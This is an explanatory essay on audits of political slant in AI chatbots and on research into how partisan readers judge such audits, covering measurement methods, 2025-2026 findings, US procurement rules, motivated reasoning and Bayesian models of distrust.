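# How partisan audiences interpret audits and studies of AI political bias

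## What an audit of AI political bias claims

A bias audit is a systematic test of whether an AI system's answers favour one political side. The systems tested are almost always large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. These models learn from huge quantities of text and answer in ordinary language. Academics, think tanks and newspapers carry out bias audits, as do the companies that build the models. A company's audit of its own model is called a self-evaluation. Auditors report a slant, meaning which party or ideology the answers favour and by how much.

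Most audits are American, and most of their American readers have a partisan stake in the result. Donald Trump and other conservatives have accused chatbot makers of bias against them, and many audits seem to support that claim. A Democrat may doubt the test used in such an audit, just as a Republican may doubt an audit that found no slant. Motivated reasoning (processing evidence to reach a desired conclusion) could explain both reactions, but so could ordinary caution, because there are many reasons to doubt an audit. No published experiment appears to have varied the direction of an audit's result and measured who believes it, so much of the evidence about these readers must be inferred from research on fact-checking, science and news.

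### Four ways to measure slant

Early auditors mostly gave models political questionnaires written for people, and many auditors still do. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) put American survey questions to 43 models in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*. One question was whether to use the military to stop people from crossing the border illegally, and the model had to pick one of five options, from "Strongly favor" to "Strongly oppose". The auditor then converts the answers into a position on a political scale. The method is easy to adapt to other countries. A Danish team used it in February and March 2026 with the online tests that match Danish voters to candidates, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

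People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, though, so other auditors study free text. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared what models write with what members of Congress say. Rozado used the congressional record to pick 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and 1,000 that Republicans use much more than Democrats ("illegal immigrants", "tax increases"). The models then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Rozado measured how much each model's use of these phrases differed from each party's, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. A model counts as left-leaning if its text is closer to the Democrats' speech than to the Republicans'.

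The same report also used an AI judge, a language model that scores its own or another model's answers. Rozado had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses AI judges in a more elaborate test with 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's city becomes a "sanctuary city" for immigrants, a friend says that neighbours need protection, and the model has to describe its thoughts and feelings. Three more stages follow, with divided loyalties, a deadline and a final reckoning. Three AI judges score every answer on ten traits, five liberal (such as egalitarianism) and five conservative (such as respect for tradition). A weighted sum of the scores places the model between −100 (fully right) and +100 (fully left).

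Finally, an auditor can ask people to judge whether AI answers look slanted, as researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University did with 10,000 Americans. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, used the researchers' questions for a test by The Washington Post. The Dartmouth and Stanford study measured perceived slant, which may differ from the score that a questionnaire or a program would give the same answer.

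### What a result depends on

All four methods require the auditor to choose which model to test and under what settings, which questions to ask, what to count as neutral, and who does the judging.

ChatGPT's underlying model changes every few months, and any one version can answer differently depending on its instructions and how long its answer can be. Schaul queried the models through the developer interface, with personalisation off and a limit of 30 words. A Democrat can fairly object that 30 words leave little room for the other side of an argument, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, made much the same complaint. A Republican who reads a company's reassuring self-evaluation can also fairly object that the company picked the settings. The exact wording of the prompt may matter less than critics suppose. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026)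 tested seven models on three questionnaires, using ten different phrasings. Differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in scores on the scales it lists, and phrasing for less than 2%. Earlier researchers had found that small paraphrases could change a model's score, so the question is still open, but this is decent evidence that questionnaire scores are more than noise.

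Readers can also dispute the choice of questions. The Post's list included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Readers can disagree about whether a model that argues only against conquest leans left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* included the objection that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a "balanced" answer would distort the facts. Many Democrats would agree. A Republican can point out that models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

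A questionnaire's scale may also not measure the trait it is named for. The Political Compass, a popular online test, places people on an economic axis and on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared models' scores across questionnaires, the economic axes were very strongly correlated (above 0.9). The Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with another test's authority scale, but a strong one (0.72) with that test's scale of cultural progressivism. A headline that calls a chatbot "libertarian left" therefore probably means that it is economically left-wing and culturally progressive. The questionnaire scores also did not predict the mistakes that models made in labelling the slant of 1,063 news articles, so readers of either party may doubt that the scores predict other behavior.

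To measure slant, an auditor has to choose a standard of neutrality. The standard could be the average voter's opinion, the midpoint between the two parties, an answer that gives both sides, or equal treatment of mirror-image requests, and the same answer can be neutral by one standard and slanted by another. Schaul notes that many scholars think neutrality is impossible, since even a middle position is a position and tends to help the stronger side.

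A score of zero in Rozado's phrase-counting method may not mean that a text is neutral. Phrases that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, ordinary prose would look Democratic. Rozado raises this possibility but doesn't resolve it. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings of AllSides, a company that grades outlets from left to right. That is a good sign that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show which score is neutral, because the correlation would stay the same if every score shifted left by the same amount.

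Khetan and Khetan ran the more direct check. They gave their AI judges three control answers: one plainly left-wing, one plainly right-wing and one balanced. On the scale from −100 to +100, the left-wing answer averaged +50, the right-wing one −62 and the balanced one +15.5. A Democrat can conclude that the judges exaggerate every left lean, while a Republican can conclude that the "balanced" answer did lean left and the judges scored it correctly. One control answer of each kind is not enough to rule out either reading.

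The two researchers chose models from different points on the political spectrum as judges (versions of Grok, GPT and Claude) and found that they agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But the three judges also agreed closely in placing the balanced answer left of centre, so their agreement shows that they were consistent but is little evidence that they were accurate. Claude was also both a judge and one of the models tested, a conflict that the researchers acknowledge. Human judges have political views too. Some Republicans will distrust a Washington Post reporter who sorts answers into left and right, and some Democrats will distrust Rozado's report because the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published it. Rozado concedes that any method is open to criticism and that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking.

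### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Most auditors found a left lean in most models. Peng and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and placed the majority at centre-left or left. In January 2025, Rozado reported a left lean, of varying strength, in every conversational model on a ranking that combined four methods. The models in both studies are now outdated. Sakhawat and colleagues, in the March 2026 version of their paper, found about 96% of models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. Khetan and Khetan, also in 2026, found that seven of eight models averaged between +25 and +39, where positive scores indicate a left lean. If zero were set at the score of their balanced answer, those seven would average between +9 and +23, a much smaller lean but still to the left.

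Audits using quite different methods agree on the direction of the lean, but not on its size or on how the models rank. In the Post's test of June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%. Yet early in 2025 Rozado had ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro among the most slanted models. Google may have changed its model, or the two tests may measure different things, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. The lean also varies with the subject. The models Khetan and Khetan tested scored about 17 out of 20 for egalitarianism, 7 for attachment to tradition and 6 for deference to authority.

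Some widely reported figures are only partly about slant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found that answers about elections from four leading chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure is damning, but it combines slant with error and doesn't show which side the slant favored.

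Auditors disagree about Grok's political leaning, which interests both parties because Elon Musk has promoted it as an "anti-woke" chatbot. Anthropic included Grok in its November 2025 self-evaluation of Claude, which used AI judges to compare answers to paired requests from opposite political sides. The figure below comes from eWeek's *Anthropic*.

| Source | Model and date of the audit | Method | Result for Grok |
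|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Grok Beta, January 2025 | Four methods combined | Moderate left lean, second least slanted in the ranking |
| eWeek | Grok 4, November 2025 | AI judge, paired requests | 96% even-handed |
| Khetan and Khetan | Grok, 2026 | Three AI judges, role-play | −7.8, slightly right, not statistically significant |
| Schaul | Grok 4.3, June 2026 | Reporter's scoring | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more often wholly left-leaning ones |

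These results conflict less than they seem to. The studies tested different versions, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* identifies Grok as the only one of seven chatbots that changed noticeably as Washington politics shifted. The studies also measured different things. A model can help a conservative and a progressive equally well with their essays, and so do well on paired requests, but still take the progressive side when someone asks for its own view. Finally, a model that leans left on some issues and right on others can average out near the centre while giving few balanced answers. Grok's scores in the role-play test varied far more from scenario to scenario than most other models' did, which is why its average of −7.8 over 20 scenarios is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

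### Why the findings have political stakes

Since 2025, a model's political slant has also affected whether US federal agencies may buy it. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July, tells agency heads to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" models give factual answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order covers only government purchases, but a vendor that breaks the terms and does not correct the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

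The order bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. An audit measures a model's answers, which do not reveal intent. A left lean could come from the text the model learned from, the people the company hired to rate its answers, or deliberate instructions. Even a flawless audit that found a strong left lean would not by itself prove that a developer broke the order.

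The rules for carrying out the order also require less than some news coverage suggests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. The official text, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, has two tiers. In the lower tier, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a channel for complaints. In the upper tier, agencies may request the results of bias tests if they think the planned use calls for them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the rules leave vendors to evaluate themselves and do not cover many existing contracts.

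The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" but kept a right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The next day, the Pentagon told military buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and supplied template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

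Schaul reports that Democrats feared Trump's order would start to tilt AI to the right. The wording gives them some grounds, since DEI is the only dogma the order names, though the budget office left those words out when it restated the principle. Civil-liberties lawyers worry about the discretion involved. In an interview for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but warned that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Hickok's organisation and other critics of the administration told the budget office that Grok's output, including talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa, violated the order's neutrality rule. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok.

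## Motivated reasoning and reasonable distrust

A Republican who dismisses Anthropic's self-evaluation of Claude may be looking for a reason to reject a result they dislike, which would be motivated reasoning. Or they may think a company would give its own product good marks whatever the truth was, a doubt that someone with no interest in politics could share. That would be reasonable distrust, which means discounting evidence because its source seems unreliable, without wanting a particular conclusion. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from the dismissal alone.

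### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Psychologists have long had trouble distinguishing motivated reasoning from reasonable inference. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions about themselves because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. Kunda (1990) replied in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* with an influential account of how people's wishes could affect their reasoning.

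In Kunda's terms, a person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular one. An accuracy goal leads people to use the memories, beliefs and rules of thumb that seem most appropriate, while a directional goal leads them to use those most likely to produce the answer they want. Kunda called both "motivated reasoning", but later writers mostly keep the term for the directional kind, also called directional reasoning.

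Experimenters usually create an accuracy goal by giving participants more reason to avoid mistakes, for instance by warning them that they will have to justify their judgements to other people. Warned participants think harder and rely less on first impressions, but they don't always reason better. Extra effort helps little if they don't know a better method, and in one experiment the warning made irrelevant information more likely to sway people's predictions. A reader who sincerely wants to know whether ChatGPT leans left can therefore still misread an audit.

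Directional goals have limits too, because people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda proposed that they try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and accept the desired conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that their search for supporting facts is one-sided, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

A reader who dislikes a bias audit is more likely to think of the 30-word limit, the AI judge or the organisation that published the work than to think "I don't want this to be true". These are real weaknesses, and almost every audit has some, so a motivated reader can usually find something to object to. Because the objections may also be good ones, it is hard to infer the reader's motive from their quality.

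### Biased assimilation

Biased assimilation means rating evidence for one's own view as better than equally strong evidence against it. Kunda describes the best-known demonstration, published by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies that used different methods, one supporting the claim that the death penalty deters crime and one opposing it. Participants criticised the methods of whichever study contradicted them, pointing to small samples or missing controls, and were less critical of the other. After reading both studies, the two groups disagreed more than before.

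The researchers in that experiment also gave participants criticisms of each study. After reading a single study, but before seeing the criticisms, all the participants moved towards its conclusion, whatever their initial view. Kunda took this as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. If so, ready-made criticism may be a large part of why people reject unwelcome findings. A company that does badly in an audit can supply such criticism, as Anthropic did when it complained about the Post's word limit.

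Kunda conceded that the 1979 result can be explained without motivated reasoning, because a study that contradicts what people already believe may seem less plausible to them. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda tried to rule out this explanation with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine but were not at risk. The women differed in this way only when the article described the risk as serious.

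Kunda's experiment is decent evidence that a wish can change how people rate research. But it worked because Kunda could find people who held the same belief but had no stake in the result, and such people are rare in party politics. A Republican who wants an audit to find a left lean probably already expects it to.

### Hostile media perception

Partisans often complain about the news, which they would have little reason to do if they found support for their side in everything they read. Hostile media perception is the tendency of opposed partisans to each see the same coverage as slanted against their side. Vallone, Ross and Lepper gave the classic demonstration in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985).

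The researchers began with a telephone survey of 160 registered voters, three days before the 1980 presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it had gone against their own candidate. They then asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. By then the election was over, and few of the participants felt strongly about either man.

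So the researchers looked for a subject that people did feel strongly about. In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and American television networks examined how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments, 36 minutes in all. Sixty-eight of the students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. Their average answers were as follows.

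| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. Partisans may agree about what a programme contains but disagree about what a fair programme would contain. Someone who is sure that one side is right will see a report that treats both sides equally as unfair. Partisans may also perceive or remember different content, as the counts of favourable and unfavourable references suggest. Differences in perceived content could not explain all of the disagreement, because the two groups still disagreed about how biased the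 coverage was after the researchers controlled for those differences statistically.

The neutral students' answers were much closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warned against concluding from this that the pro-Israeli students were right. The researchers had no measure of how slanted the programmes actually were, and the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two camps. The study therefore shows that at least one group misjudged the coverage, but not which group or by how much.

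It is also unclear whether wishful thinking was involved. Both groups of partisans predicted that the programmes would turn neutral viewers against their own side, which they can hardly have wanted to believe. Partisans who rated their own knowledge higher also tended to see more hostility (the correlation was 0.31 in the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 in the pro-Arab group). The researchers suggested that knowledgeable viewers can think of more facts that a fair programme should have included. But knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated in this sample, so the study could not separate their effects.

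Hostile media perception could affect how people see both a chatbot's answers and an audit of those answers. An answer that gives both sides of an argument will look slanted to a user who thinks one side is false. If an auditor reports that some answers lean left and some lean right, biased assimilation would lead each party to take the report as support for its own view, while hostile media perception would lead each to see the auditor as working for the other side. Which reaction occurs may depend on whether readers treat the audit as evidence or as a referee's verdict. Vallone and colleagues expected their findings to extend to referees and other mediators, but they did not test this.

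A later test came closer to ruling out ordinary distrust. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz (2022) gave Americans short, neutral news stories randomly labeled as CNN or Fox News. The stories were about the police in one experiment (817 participants) and COVID-19 rules in another (819 participants). Two or three weeks earlier, participants had said how biased they thought each outlet was and what they thought of the police or the rules, so the researchers could adjust for those opinions.

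On three of the four stories, conservatives saw more bias under the CNN label and liberals saw more under the Fox label. The exception was a story about a police officer who saved a civilian's life, probably because there was little in it to argue about. For each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale, the difference in perceived bias between the CNN and Fox versions shifted by 0.15 to 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 4. That adds up to about 0.9 to 1.4 points from one end of the political scale to the other, which is large. The labels had little effect on people's willingness to share the stories.

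The two researchers concluded that political motivation, rather than prior opinion, drives the effect. Their adjustment makes this more likely but doesn't settle it. A conservative might consider CNN fairly reliable in general and still distrust its reporting on police shootings, and a question about the outlet as a whole wouldn't capture that distrust. Experimenters also can't assign people their politics at random.

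### How two readers without a motive can disagree

It helps to work out how far apart reasonable distrust alone can drive two people. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely in either case has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

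Suppose two readers each think it 50% likely that a model leans left, and an auditor then reports that it does. Both readers believe that an honest auditor gets the answer right 90% of the time and that a dishonest one reports "left" regardless of the truth. They differ only in how much they trust this auditor. The trusting reader is 90% sure that the auditor is honest, and the wary reader is only 30% sure.

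If the model does lean left, the trusting reader expects a "left" report with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 (an honest auditor who gets it right) plus 0.1 × 1 (a dishonest auditor), or 0.91. If the model does not lean left, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 plus 0.1 × 1, or 0.19. The likelihood ratio is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8, so a "left" report raises the trusting reader's odds that the model leans left from 1:1 to about 4.8:1, a probability of about 83%.

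For the wary reader, the two probabilities are 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73. Their ratio is only about 1.3, so the wary reader moves from 50% to about 57%.

Neither reader wanted a particular answer. They started from the same belief, read the same report and applied the same rule correctly, yet they ended up 26 percentage points apart.

The gap depends on what the auditor reports. If the auditor had found no left lean, both readers would have known that the auditor was honest, because a dishonest one would never have reported that, and both would have dropped to 10%. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, make the similar point that a liberal news outlet that criticises a Democrat may gain credibility among conservatives.

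Distrust can even shift a person's belief away from what a report found. If the wary reader believes that a dishonest auditor always reports the opposite of the truth, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.73, and the "left" report lowers the reader's belief from 50% to 27%. Researchers call this a backfire or backlash effect, and many have taken it as a clear sign of bias. Druckman and McGrath point out that someone who wants only the truth may react this way to a speaker whose interests seem opposed to their own.

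### Why rejection does not reveal a motive

When a climate sceptic reads a scientific report and remains a sceptic, the reader may have rejected the report because it threatened a cherished belief or because the reader has little faith in climate scientists. The political scientists Druckman and McGrath call this an observational equivalence problem because both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't show which is right. They add that researchers tend to assume everyone shares their own idea of a credible source, and then infer a hidden motive when someone rejects that source. They argue that the climate studies contain little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, and do not claim that it is rare.

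The equivalence is easy to see in numbers. The economist Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models a motivated reasoner as someone who follows Bayes' rule but acts as if an extra signal had arrived, pointing towards the more attractive conclusion. In odds form, this adds one more factor to the multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × pull of the motive

For a reader with no motive, the last factor is 1. A Democrat might trust the auditor as much as the trusting reader does but hate to learn that the model leans left. If that motive multiplies the odds by about 0.28, they become 4.8 × 0.28, or about 1.3. That is a probability of 57%, the same as the wary reader's.

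Changing an audit's reported result and seeing who believes it is not enough to identify motivated reasoning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes the same audit to everyone but tells half of them that it found a left lean and half that it found a right lean. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design "outcome switching" and explain its limitation. Changing the result affects both how welcome the audit is and how well it fits with the participant's other beliefs. A Republican who has read about a dozen audits that found a left lean has good reason to be surprised by one that found the opposite, and may sensibly suspect a mistake. Tappin and colleagues have the same objection to "party cue" experiments, in which the researcher attributes the same information to a friendly or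 an unfriendly source. The label changes both how welcome the information is and how reliable it seems, so the experimenter can't tell which change affected the participant's response.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) build on a formal treatment by Little and frame the problem in terms of people's prior beliefs. A person may be confident of something because of real evidence or because they want it to be true. In both cases, they react to new information in much the same way. Even a researcher who knows exactly what someone believed before and after reading an audit can't tell whether the change was rational without knowing how that person interpreted the audit.

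Prior beliefs can also affect how much a person trusts an auditor. Suppose that two readers are each 50% sure that the auditor from the example is honest, but one thinks it 90% likely that the model leans left and the other only 10%. After a "left" report, by Bayes' rule, the first reader's trust in the auditor falls to 45% and the second's to 15%. This looks just like biased assimilation, even though neither reader wants the audit to reach a particular result.

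Scholars disagree about how to classify such a case. Druckman and McGrath say that people who want to be accurate judge evidence independently of their prior beliefs, a standard the sceptic doesn't meet. The philosopher Williams (2023) disagrees in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, arguing that when people are unsure whether a source is reliable, even ideally rational ones will use what they already believe to judge it. This seems right, as scientists are justified in being harder on a study that contradicts a well-established finding.

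There are at least two other explanations for a hostile reaction. One is belief bias. People find it hard to judge an argument fairly when they disagree with its conclusion, even one as neutral as "Mice are insects", and they make this error without wanting the conclusion to be true or false. The other is that people may not mean what they tell a pollster. Someone who calls an audit worthless may be showing support for a party, much as a football fan disputes a penalty they know is fair.

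### Whether distrust can itself be motivated

A weak point in the argument from distrust is that it doesn't account for the wary reader's initial estimate that the auditor had a 30% chance of being honest. Bayes' rule takes that estimate as an input. The reader may have formed it because the auditor's earlier work was full of errors, or because the auditor's findings were unwelcome. Williams attributes a reply of this kind to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who accepts that participants in these experiments may be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, but suggests that motivated reasoning produced many of those beliefs.

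*The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, by Little, presents a model in which a wish to believe one thing also distorts beliefs about related things, so people with different wishes come to different conclusions about whether the media are biased. Applied to audits, the model implies that a Democrat who wants to think chatbots are fair can protect that belief by deciding that auditors who say otherwise are too partisan to trust. Given that distrust, the Democrat can weigh every new audit correctly and never change their mind.

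Williams accepts that this may be true but points out that the experiments can't establish it, because people arrive at the laboratory with their beliefs already formed and the researcher sees only what they do next. Inaccurate and one-sided beliefs don't prove motivated reasoning either, since people who care only about the truth will end up with them if the sources they trust mislead them. Someone who thinks a party's distrust of auditors is motivated therefore needs separate evidence of where the distrust came from.

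Williams nevertheless believes that partisan motives are real and important. Williams argues that a sufficiently creative critic can explain almost any experiment without mentioning motives, so researchers should also ask which theory most simply explains all the findings. On Williams' theory, supporting a party gives people a reason to argue for it, and they unconsciously begin to handle information as a press secretary would. Press secretaries need arguments they can defend in public, which would explain why partisans don't simply believe whatever they like. The theory might also explain hostile media perception, because claiming that the news is against one's side is useful to an advocate, even though believing it is unpleasant.

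There is also evidence on the other side, some of which Williams cites. Partisans often change their minds when they get good arguments against their party's position. That would be surprising if wishes fully controlled what they believed and whom they trusted, but less so if wishes are one influence among several, which is probably the safest reading of the theory.

### How a study can separate the two

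Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a successful test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motive itself. If the experimenter decides at random who has a reason to want a conclusion, people with and without the motive will have the same prior beliefs on average, so any difference between them must come from the experiment.

It is difficult to give people a motive without also giving them information, so Little and Nunnari varied the order of events. They told some participants that they would have to argue for a ballot proposition and others that they would have to argue against it. Some learned their side before they read about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. By the end, everybody on a given side knew the same facts, so a perfectly rational participant should reach the same view in either order. If people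 who knew their side in advance end up more favourable to it, the motive has probably affected how they read. Little and Nunnari found this effect when people had to argue a case, but not from party endorsements alone.

Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. If people reject good advice from the other party because they hate to agree with it, a large enough bonus should persuade them to take it. If they sincerely think the advice is bad, the bonus will make no difference. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, compared a maximum bonus of one cent with one of ten dollars, and the larger bonus did not make Democrats more willing to take advice from Republicans. Payment also discourages people from giving answers just to support their party. But it can't detect motivated reasoning that has already shaped a belief, because someone who sincerely holds that belief will give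 the same answer when paid for accuracy. It also requires a correct answer. Auditors disagree about what counts as neutral, so a researcher could hardly pay people for knowing a chatbot's true slant, but could pay them for predicting what a particular test will find.

Thaler used messages whose reliability was fixed by design. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, than their number, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source, and a participant following Bayes' rule would trust both equally. Thaler's participants put more trust in whichever message suited their party, and differences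 in prior belief cannot easily explain that.

A researcher could adapt the method to audits by asking people what share of a chatbot's answers lean left, then telling them that the true figure in some test is higher or lower. This setup would be less realistic because, as Little and Nunnari note, real political information seldom comes with a known probability of being correct, and newspaper readers don't see audits presented this way.

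### What the difference means for an auditor

Distrust and a wish call for different remedies. If the auditor in the example improved the test until an honest auditor would never get the answer wrong, the wary reader, who gives this auditor a 30% chance of being honest, would move to 59% instead of 57%. An auditor who the same reader was 90% sure was honest could have moved the reader to 83% with the old, less accurate test. So when readers doubt the auditor's honesty, finding an auditor they trust helps far more than refining the method. Druckman and McGrath similarly advise people who communicate about climate change to find out what kind of evidence their audience considers credible and offer that, even if scientists would choose something else.

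A more trustworthy source has less effect on a reader who wishes for a particular conclusion. If the Democrat whose wish multiplied the odds by 0.28 read an audit by someone whose honesty was beyond doubt, this reader would move to about 71%, while a reader without the wish would reach 90%. The evidence still has some effect, as Kunda's account would predict, and an auditor can increase that effect by removing the easy objections, but the wish remains. For readers like this, Druckman and McGrath suggest encouraging a goal of accuracy, or presenting the finding in a way that does not threaten the reader's identity or values, although they admit that researchers know little about which presentations work for whom. Even 71% may be too optimistic, since it assumes that the wish does not affect the reader's trust. If wishes also shape trust, as in Little's model, the Democrat may soon find a reason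 to doubt the new auditor as well.

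## Experiments that give partisans unwelcome evidence

Researchers have been giving people evidence against their own side since at least the 1970s. The results look contradictory unless one separates how people rate the evidence from how much it changes their beliefs. Partisans tend to give unwelcome evidence lower ratings, but in most recent experiments their beliefs also moved slightly towards it.

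### The death-penalty experiment and its repetition

Kunda cited an experiment on biased assimilation from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half of them supporters and half opponents. The students read two studies that the researchers had made up. One compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers varied which study found a deterrent effect, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

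Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people they had recruited online in 2014. Participants in both experiments rated how well each study was done, using negative numbers for a bad study and positive numbers for a good one.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
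| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Each side rated the study it agreed with higher, by roughly two to three points, and also rated it more convincing. Biased assimilation, in the sense of uneven ratings, is therefore a solid finding. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and search harder for ways to refute them, which is a likely mechanism for the bias.

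Lord and colleagues also claimed that mixed evidence had driven the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment reported becoming more favourable to it (by 1.5 points), and opponents reported becoming less favourable (by 1.7).

This second finding is much weaker than the first. The researchers had asked students how much their views had changed, and a committed opponent may answer by restating their opposition. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed polarisation in self-reported change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's answers before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation does happen after mixed evidence, but not often.

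The experiment also had no comparison group. All 48 students read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no way to tell how either study affected their beliefs. Even real polarisation would not prove bias, since Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarise too.

The 2014 repetition also weakens Kunda's inference that people accept unwelcome evidence until they see criticism of it. In 1979, opponents of the death penalty reported moving 0.4 points towards the pro-deterrence study after seeing only its result, and 0.9 points away from it after seeing the details, criticisms and rebuttals. In 2014, opponents reported moving 0.4 points away before they saw any criticism, although that figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Criticism probably helps people reject a finding, but they may also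 reject it without seeing any criticism.

### Tables with a correct answer

Two people can honestly disagree about how well a study was done, so some experimenters use problems that have a correct answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers. In one version, the table showed whether a skin cream helped patients with a rash. In another, it showed whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream table. On the gun table, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

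Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. So it is probably safer to assume that numerical skill makes little difference either way than that the readers best able to follow an audit are generally the most biased about it.

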